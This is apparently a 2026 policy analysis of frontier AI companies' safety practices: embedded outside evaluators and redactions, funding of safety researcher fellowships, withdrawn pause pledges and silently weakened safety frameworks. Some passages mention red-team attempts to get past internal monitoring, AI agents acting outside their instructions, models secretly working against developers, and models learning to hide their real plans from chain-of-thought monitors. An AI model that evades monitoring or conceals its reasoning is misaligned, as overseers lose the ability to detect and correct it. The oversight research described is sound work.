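Pre-release testing was still short more than a year later. METR had ten business days of access to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on September 1, 2026. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

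### The access that evaluators gained in autumn 2026

Later that September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer host a team of outside evaluators with access similar to employees', and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. On October 15, the company announced that it had begun with six people from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the evaluators had company equipment and workspace. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on risk.

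METR decides what to publish. Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in categories that the two sides set in advance. These include customer data, communications with lawyers and information about how Anthropic builds its models, according to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

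OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information and delay publication.

| Arrangement | Subject | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
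| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Redactions in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models, data and staff, for four months | Redactions of confidential information, and limits on using what staff say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks | Redactions of non-public information, and no results on internal models |

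Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish those results. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says this isn't "employee-level" access.

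Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. This right matters because Apollo can publish a problem it learns about from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm the problem, Apollo can say so.

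METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed, and can set its own priorities within the access it has. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this to contract work. By the standard of the first section, Goodfire's work is mostly a private service, though the company also intends to publish some of what it learns.

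Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but considers them a retreat from Altman's pledge. That criticism seems right if OpenAI plans to do nothing more. As a first step, the agreements give outsiders a view of training that they didn't have in 2025.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has completed a large study inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster the company is improving its models, and how much of the increase comes from using AI to do the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

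METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't be surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The access let METR check what Anthropic had told the public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public statement was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it how close the estimate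 was to two.

Anthropic's safety policy calls for action when AI speeds up progress enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but said that these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, so METR's criticism may not have been the reason.

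However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

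The evidence that remains public can't settle the question. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions give figures from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR's confidence in a figure of about two therefore depends partly on evidence that outsiders can't examine. So does its 80% estimate, which is probably more important for anyone deciding whether AI development should slow down.

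Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions has merit. If a company has found a way to do research twice as fast, publishing the details could speed up its rivals too, which most people who worry about the race wouldn't want. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so outsiders can't tell from the stated reason how much safety influenced the decision. A government agency could review the evidence without sharing it with competitors, which would address the safety concern and mean that METR was not the only outside judge.

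Earlier redactions in METR's work had been much lighter. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato of METR listed the redactions, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none affected the conclusions. In March 2026 METR examined five redactions in Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. It judged that lifting them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR noted no important redactions beyond those it marked in the report.

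How much companies disclose probably depends on the subject. Rivals gain little from learning whether a competitor's model might misbehave, but a lot from learning how the competitor speeds up its research. As AI does more of that research, more of the evidence about risk will also be commercially valuable, and companies will have more reason to redact it.

The November assessment may not show how Anthropic's new arrangement will work, because METR started it two months before Anthropic announced the terms in October. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, while the new terms limit redactions to agreed categories. If those categories include everything that might help a competitor, though, the new terms will make little difference.

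### Why access grew

Outside evaluators gained more access despite competition, some of it before the incidents of summer and autumn 2026. METR's *Updates* lists a review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025 and a three-week attempt to get past Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026. In the autumn, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tried the same at OpenAI. They found that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, which it has since started to do. Admitting outside evaluators can therefore benefit the company itself, as OpenAI got a serious gap in its security fixed.

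Access grew fastest after August 2026, when reports of AI agents acting outside their instructions were appearing every week or two. Companies then had a lot to gain from looking accountable. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that Anthropic was under pressure to assure investors that safety problems wouldn't get in the way, and that it devoted much of its investor presentation to its safety measures. Both companies had signed the White House Accord, which includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and some US states had begun to write audits into law.

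Admitting evaluators also costs a company less than delaying a model. METR doesn't charge Anthropic, and it takes donations from individuals, charities and government bodies but not from AI companies or their staff. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Anthropic provides desks, laptops, free use of its models and its employees' time. Donors therefore pay for much of this public good, and the company mainly risks an unfavourable report, which it has the right to redact but can't prevent.

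Incidents, investors and expected rules probably explain most of the increase in outside evaluators' access. Rivalry may also have helped, since Altman would have looked bad without a public commitment once Amodei had made one. OpenAI then offered somewhat less than Anthropic had, much as most of the conditional cooperators in the Zurich experiment gave a little less than the others. Competition has affected what evaluators can publish more than whether they get access.

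A company that admits outside evaluators for its own benefit can stop when the benefit ends. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff to monitor such a large company. Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting its admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners.

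METR's record supports the charge that it is powerless more than the charge that it depends on the companies it evaluates. In May 2026 METR wrote that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the company for relying on a small and poorly designed staff survey. Anthropic gave METR more access five months later. The company may have wanted real criticism, or it may have needed a credible evaluator before a share sale.

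OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027. It would involve broader and deeper access, but they haven't agreed on the details.

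## Who trains safety researchers, and who pays for it?

Since early 2025, Anthropic has paid more than 200 people to learn safety research, and most of those who finished didn't join the company. This is a puzzling choice for a business, because trained researchers can take their new skills to a competitor. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1912 that this risk would lead companies to train too few workers.

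### Why an employer might pay for general skills

Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, distinguished general skills, useful to many employers, from specific skills, useful only to the current one. Knowing how to test a language model for deception is a general skill, while knowing a company's internal software is a specific one.

Suppose training costs 15 and raises what a researcher produces in a year from 100 to 150. If employers compete freely, rivals will offer the trained researcher up to 150, so the company that paid for the training has to pay 150 too and can't recover the 15. Becker concluded that people would still get trained, because a researcher whose pay will rise by 50 will gladly cover the 15, for example by accepting lower pay while learning.

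Employers often do pay for general training. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) explains this by dropping the assumption of free competition. Training may then raise pay less than productivity, for instance because other employers can't tell how good a worker is. Suppose an untrained researcher produces 100 and earns 90, while a trained one produces 150 and earns 120. Training raises the company's profit by 20, from 10 to 30, which more than covers the cost of 15. If the trained researcher earned 140 instead, the profit would be 10 with or without training, so the company wouldn't pay for it.

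Even an employer that pays for training may provide too little of it. In the example, the company would reject training that costs 30 but would raise output by 50. If trained and untrained researchers are equally likely to leave, the company recovers the 15 it spends on training only if at least 75% of them stay.

Acemoglu and Pischke's main evidence comes from German apprenticeships, which follow a set curriculum and end with an outside exam. In 1991, an apprentice cost the employer almost 30,000 marks a year and did work worth about 12,000. Under very cautious assumptions about both figures, smaller firms made money on their apprentices, but firms with at least 500 employees still lost about 7,500 marks a year on each. American temp agencies are a closer parallel to a fellowship. Most large agencies taught clerical and computer skills for free to anyone willing, with no obligation to work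 for the agency afterwards.

AI companies can have reason to pay for training safety researchers, even though the methods work on any company's models and rivals can see who is good from the papers fellows publish. Fellows do useful research while they learn, just as German apprentices did useful work, and a company learns much more about a candidate from four months of working together than from an interview.

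### The main routes into the field

Anthropic and OpenAI run their own fellowships. Staff from both companies and from Google DeepMind also mentor at MATS, an independent nonprofit that has trained more safety researchers than Anthropic's fellowship.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Computing budget | Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month | Over 200 since early 2025 |
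| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend, amount not announced | Credits for OpenAI's models | Not announced |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month, plus housing and meals | $8,000 a month | About 120 in the summer cohort |

Anthropic's fellowship originally lasted six months and now lasts four. Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from the programme, including Petri and the software for tracing how a model arrives at an answer. An earlier Anthropic job posting said that over 40% of fellows had received a full-time offer, while the more recent figure is that over 35% joined. These figures could both be right if some fellows turned the offer down.

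At about $125,000 per fellow, 200 fellows would cost $25 million. If 35% joined Anthropic, the company would spend roughly $360,000 per recruit, not counting its mentors' time. That would be a lot for recruitment alone, but Anthropic also gets four months of research from every fellow, including those who go elsewhere. One fellow's method for quickly blocking new jailbreaks became a key part of the safeguards on Anthropic's more capable models.

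OpenAI (2026) announced its fellowship in April as a pilot running from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. OpenAI mentors the fellows and expects them to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset, but they can't use its internal systems. No fellows have completed the programme yet. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that the announcement came hours after a New Yorker investigation reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams. OpenAI must have planned the programme before that day, though it may have timed the announcement deliberately.

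MATS has trained over 527 researchers since late 2021, according to its *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. It pays about a third of Anthropic's weekly stipend, so its fellows bear more of the cost themselves, much as Becker predicted. After the main programme, over 80% of fellows get a further six to twelve months of funded research. Smaller programmes offer similar training. Pivotal advertises *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, with a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000 and mentors from organisations including Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

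MATS says that 80% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. They have gone to frontier developers, nonprofits, universities and the UK's AI Security Institute, and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* says that around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. One of these is Apollo Research, which now has evaluators inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, trained at MATS under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

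These figures show little about how much difference the training made. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reports that nobody seems to have studied how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a survey of several hundred AI safety workers by Coefficient Giving, which gives more money to the field than any other funder. More than six in ten of them credited a particular project of this kind with being a major influence on their career, but people aren't very good at judging what they would have done otherwise. MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025 and cautions that the 123 who replied were disproportionately engaged and successful.

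### Grants and access for outside researchers

Companies can also support researchers who never join a fellowship. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on their mentoring, funding and model access for outside safety researchers. It found mentoring and funding only at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The index grades broad areas, so it doesn't score this support separately. It also omits OpenAI's fellowship, although OpenAI announced it two months before the index stopped collecting evidence.

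Anthropic and OpenAI each give approved researchers free use of their models, usually worth up to $1,000. An Anthropic fellow's computing budget works out to $1,000 every two days. Both companies reserve deeper access, such as use of unreleased models, for a few outside testers.

OpenAI has also committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for research on how large numbers of AI agents behave together. Google is offering this money with several partners and didn't state its own share. The index credits Google DeepMind with another fund of $5 million to $15 million a year, but its source is a third-party website.

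The index found no such mentoring or grants at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. But DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral let anyone download models, so outsiders can retrain them and study how they work inside. DeepSeek also releases copies saved partway through training. For some research, this access is more useful than $1,000 of credit on a closed model. These releases aren't necessarily a contribution to safety research, since the companies have commercial reasons for them, and outsiders still have to pay for the computers. xAI is the only one of the nine companies for which the index found no support of any kind.

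### Philanthropy's share of the bill

Donors pay for nearly all of MATS. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.9 million in cash donations for 2025, of which $20.0 million, or 96%, came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with it. No AI company appears among the cash donors. Google gave credits worth an estimated $100,000 that year, and OpenAI gave access to its products worth $120,000 in March 2026. Anthropic's listed contribution is $35,000 in credits in 2024.

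The companies' larger contribution is their employees' time. In summer 2026, MATS had about 100 mentors, many of them from frontier developers, for 120 fellows. Nobody publishes how many hours these mentors spend or what that time is worth, so the accounts understate what the companies give.

Even company fellowships may depend partly on donors. OpenAI's fellows can work at Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that Coefficient Giving funds, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a post by a member of the funder's staff. OpenAI may be paying Constellation for the space, however.

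Governments contribute through the Alignment Project and by letting staff at the UK's AI Security Institute mentor. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is also a partner in Google DeepMind's funding call. Governments presumably also pay for many of the doctorates that safety researchers complete before joining a company. Nobody seems to have added up these sums, so the share of the field's training that philanthropy or governments pay for is unknown. The best available figure is MATS's 96%, which covers only one programme.

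Depending on one donor carries a different risk from depending on competing companies. Coefficient Giving doesn't lose customers by funding training, so competition gives it no reason to stop, but if it changed its priorities, MATS could lose most of its budget. Coefficient Giving's staff say the immediate constraint is people rather than money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that hiring one fewer usually leaves that money unspent. The post is a recruitment advertisement, so its author had reason to emphasize the shortage.

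### A norm or a recruiting channel?

A company that trains researchers only to recruit them would probably hire many of its graduates and cut training places when it needs fewer staff. A company that is following a norm would probably keep those places open even when budgets are tight and rivals hire most of the graduates.

Anthropic's fellowship looks mainly like a recruiting channel that also benefits others. The company hires more than a third of its fellows, and its mentors propose the projects, which have to fit its research priorities. MATS also helps Anthropic recruit. At least three of the former fellows MATS features now work there, and two of them trained under Hubinger. But Anthropic says it also helps its own fellows find safety work elsewhere, and its fellowship aims for published papers, which show rivals whom to hire. A company that cared only about recruitment would have less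 reason to do either. Anthropic may do these things out of conviction, to attract good applicants, or both.

There is little sign of an industry-wide norm of mentoring or funding safety researchers. Six of the nine companies in the index have no identified mentoring or grant programme, and hardly anyone apart from the index seems to criticise them for this. By contrast, a researcher at a rival company publicly criticised the lack of a safety report for Grok 4.

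Nobody can yet say whether companies would cut fellowship places under pressure, because the fellowships have existed only during a boom. Anthropic's began in 2025 and has grown since. There are no public figures on how many fellows rivals have poached. OpenAI's decision whether to run a second cohort after February will be informative, especially if it hires few fellows from the first. A fellowship used for recruiting can survive fierce competition for staff, because companies are then most eager to find good people early. It would be more vulnerable if AI took over junior researchers' work.

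### Too few researchers, or too many in the wrong place?

Companies and donors together may be training too few people. MATS received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. Many applicants were presumably unsuitable, but about 600 reached the final stage, five for every offer. Economic theory also gives a reason to expect a shortage. In Becker's argument, researchers pay for their own training because they collect the full return through higher salaries. But a safety researcher's salary doesn't reflect the benefits to everyone else, so even a perfectly competitive market would train too few.

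More money wouldn't fix this quickly, because experienced mentors are scarce too, and teaching takes time from their own research. But today's fellows can become mentors. Nina Panickssery trained at MATS in 2023, joined Anthropic and has since mentored several groups. MATS has also started running three cohorts a year, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

The other worry is that companies draw mentors and talent away from universities and public bodies. An academic with $1,000 of free credit can't offer a student what Anthropic offers a fellow. Johannes Treutlein, for example, began a doctorate at Berkeley after MATS and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues more broadly that many recent hires at large organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, would do more good by starting programmes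 that bring new people into the field. This is the opinion of a funder whose own team supports such programmes.

Some people trained for safety end up making AI more capable. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a 2024 survey of earlier cohorts, listed three alumni who described their work as AI capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. The number is small, but MATS has trained many more people since then.

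Some people trained by company researchers also go on to work in public bodies. Joseph Bloom, who heads model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained at MATS under Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. MATS alumni have also joined research groups at Berkeley, New York University and MIT. If companies stopped lending mentors, public bodies would probably lose recruits as well.

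Nobody has published figures on how many safety researchers move from universities and government institutes to frontier developers, or how many move back. If more move to the companies than return, donors and taxpayers are paying to train staff for some of the world's most valuable businesses, which could easily afford to contribute more than credits and mentors' time.

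## Do companies hold back when it costs them?

Holding back a model gives rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, whereas companies can mentor researchers or publish tests without keeping a product off the market. Restraint should therefore be the safety practice most vulnerable to competition. Anthropic made the best-known promise of restraint in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. Later that year, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their training without any law requiring it.

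### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the documents now called safety frameworks. The policy listed dangerous abilities that future models might have, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and matched them with safeguards. Anthropic said it would pause development and release if a model was going to reach one of these abilities before the safeguards were ready.

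Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the promise always had an exception for competitors. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic widened it in October 2024 so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent safeguards, though it would also urge the US government to act. This made the promise a form of conditional cooperation. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people thought Anthropic had bound itself.

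Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, drops the promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The plans include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. But security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, which earlier versions treated as a future requirement, is now only a recommendation.

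Anthropic added two kinds of document in return. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company grades itself on but isn't bound to meet. Its Risk Reports are due every three to six months. They assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it decided to go ahead. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier developer explained such decisions in a structured way.

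Anthropic reversed its default for future safeguards without lowering any it already had. Under the old policy, it started with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals didn't match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. A company that can't tell what its rivals are doing would therefore keep strong safeguards under the old policy and weaker ones under the new.

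The new policy still commits Anthropic to delays in two situations, both involving models that could double the pace of AI progress. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. The second commitment no longer applies if even one of those competitors falls short. If there are four competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four meet it is 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them, which companies rarely give each other.

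### The argument that pausing alone does harm

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the risk of catastrophe depends on every frontier developer, so one company can't keep it low by being careful. This is hard to dispute. Anthropic then argues that if one company paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It made a similar point in June 2026 about its proposal for a joint pause. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, it conceded that a company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to others.

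Whether this is right depends on how long the pause lasts and how careless the rivals are. In Gan's model of an AI race, restraint by one of three companies lowers the risk because its rivals slow down a little too. But the model assumes all three are equally careful, so it leaves out Anthropic's main worry, that the careful company would fall behind. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in concluding that the world needs it at the frontier. Its argument is much stronger against an indefinite pause than against a short one, since a company that stops training for six weeks can still do safety research.

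Anthropic also argues that no company can meet some strict standards alone. When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it cited a report by the think tank RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would provide such help and hold its rivals to the same standards by the time models became this dangerous, but they had moved more slowly. Anthropic dropped the promise because it expected to face a choice between pausing alone and carrying on, though it acknowledges in the policy that it hadn't yet faced one.

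A further reason, which has less to do with rivals, is that Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had reached a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, stronger models are also available. And a company that must pause or pay for expensive safeguards once it declares a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it. These problems are a good reason not to tie a pause to a vague threshold, and equally a reason to let someone other than the company decide whether a threshold has been crossed.

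### Objections, and GovAI's verdict

Some critics said they no longer trusted Anthropic because it had let people believe the promise was binding, and that people now have less reason to rely on its new promises. Williams and Freund add that the promise made it more embarrassing to release an unsafe model. A pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious. The reaction will be weaker if Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead.

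Williams and Freund also worry that the many rivals that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's could now cite its change as an excuse to weaken their own, without adding anything like the Risk Reports. They also argue that if Anthropic thinks the problem needs collective action, it should have pushed harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive has since published proposals for a law.

They reacted rather negatively to the new policy at first, but became more positive as they studied it. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it openly and published more about its risks. They prefer the last option because they think it's better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company won't follow. They conclude that whether the change does more good than harm will depend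 on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

Williams and Freund were less worried than other critics, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. That assumption looks weaker now, because Anthropic paused some of its training in summer 2026 even though it hadn't promised to.

Anthropic has revised the policy at least four times since February without restoring the promise. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. The same month it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 8, adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations the policy doesn't cover. But it guarantees unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200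 employees, whereas version 3.0 had promised them to all staff with regular clearance.

Anthropic has met some of its new goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. That is encouraging, though Anthropic both sets these goals and judges whether it has met them.

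### Competitor clauses at other companies

Other companies' frameworks also contain competitor clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and notes that its adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them.

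Meta's 2025 framework has a less direct version. Its test is whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model that gives criminals nothing beyond what a rival's model already offers might not count as dangerous.

Each clause makes sense for the company that wrote it. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, filters on another achieve less. But GovAI has warned that a single defector could lower everyone's safeguards. Once one company releases an unprotected model, a second can relax its own safeguards, and a third can cite both to justify doing the same. Each can truthfully claim that its own change adds little to the total risk. In the earlier five-company example, one defection ended the norm only when complying was a heavy burden. If every company has a clause that a single rival can trigger, one defection could end the norm even when the burden is fairly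 light. OpenAI's duty to announce any change is valuable because safeguards could otherwise fall across the industry before anyone outside noticed.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index from summer 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. The institute collects public documents and companies' survey answers, and a panel of outside experts uses them to grade each company. The institute is not neutral on this subject, since in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Readers can check the finding by comparing the companies' old and new frameworks, but it is a matter of judgement whether a competitor clause weakens a pledge or voids it. The institute stopped collecting evidence in June, before OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their training.

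Anthropic's February 2026 change can't have started this trend, because OpenAI had published its clause in April 2025. Anthropic may still have influenced the trend, since it had widened its own exception in October 2024.

### Safety frameworks that weaken without notice

In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how safety frameworks change over time. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, but only seven developers had published at least two labelled versions, so the comparisons come from those seven. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions and counted a change as material if it affected, for example, what triggers a commitment, how strong the obligation is, or what the company must disclose.

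Of 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared, or survived only in another document or a non-binding section. This leaves out 173 new commitments, and counting them all as improvements would lower the share to 48%. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened even if it became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75% to 70%.

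| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

These figures are mixed and don't show the general collapse critics feared after Anthropic's change. In their 2026 revisions, Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened, while Microsoft, Naver and xAI did the opposite. However, in these figures a promise to pause counts the same as a promise to keep a list up to date. A framework can gain dozens of commitments while losing the only expensive one, so the figures are compatible with the index's finding about pause pledges.

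Zhu also asked whether a reader could learn about the changes from the company's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or blog post. Eight of the twelve revisions came with one, and the other four, all xAI's, did not. Under Zhu's strict test, a change is silent unless a reader could learn from the account that this commitment had changed and in which direction. Under the lenient test, it is silent only if the account doesn't mention that kind of commitment. If the account said only that "procedural commitments changed", for instance, a change to any procedural commitment would be silent under the strict test but not under the lenient one. Of 392 material changes in these eight revisions, 64% were silent under the strict test and 30% under the lenient one.

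Companies were less open about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. Under the strict test, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, had described one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as a doubling of its 2020–2024 rate. It removed the figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its levels. OpenAI had committed to keep giving outside researchers and governments access. It made this optional and didn't mention the change in any of the twelve items in its changelog. Zhu doesn't conclude that companies hide such changes deliberately, since the people who write accounts of the changes may just be keen to describe what they added.

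Among these developers, only Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing every edit, but it didn't publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. Of the 86 material changes in that revision, 58 were silent under the strict test and 27 under the lenient one.

Zhu relied heavily on language models to classify the changes. A Claude model made the first pass, and Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 commitments, spot-checked the others, and later re-examined those that repeat runs classified differently. Two other Claude models then classified a sample of fifty. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was material was at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want even for tentative conclusions. No one besides Zhu classified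 anything independently.

The models' classifications differed from Zhu's mainly on whether the company had fully or only partly announced a change, which affects the 64%. The 30% also depends on such judgements, because Zhu moved 84 changes from silent to partly announced during the later checks. Both percentages are therefore rough. The finding that most changes to existing commitments were for the worse is more reliable, because the two extra models' classifications gave a share within eight percentage points of Zhu's own figure for the sample.

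### Leaving models' reasoning alone

Outsiders can compare two versions of a policy, but they have no similar way to check whether a company refrains from training its models to write more acceptable reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper written with researchers from rival companies, Tomek Korbak and colleagues warned that developers could easily lose this ability. A model trained to produce reasoning that looks harmless may keep its real plans but learn to leave them out of the text. They urged developers to track how informative the reasoning remains and to consider this when deciding how to train and release models.

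A company that avoids strong training pressure on its models' reasoning gives up the chance to make that reasoning shorter, cheaper or more pleasant for customers to read. OpenAI has publicly recommended against such pressure. The researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic supported the paper's advice, but their signatures don't bind their employers.

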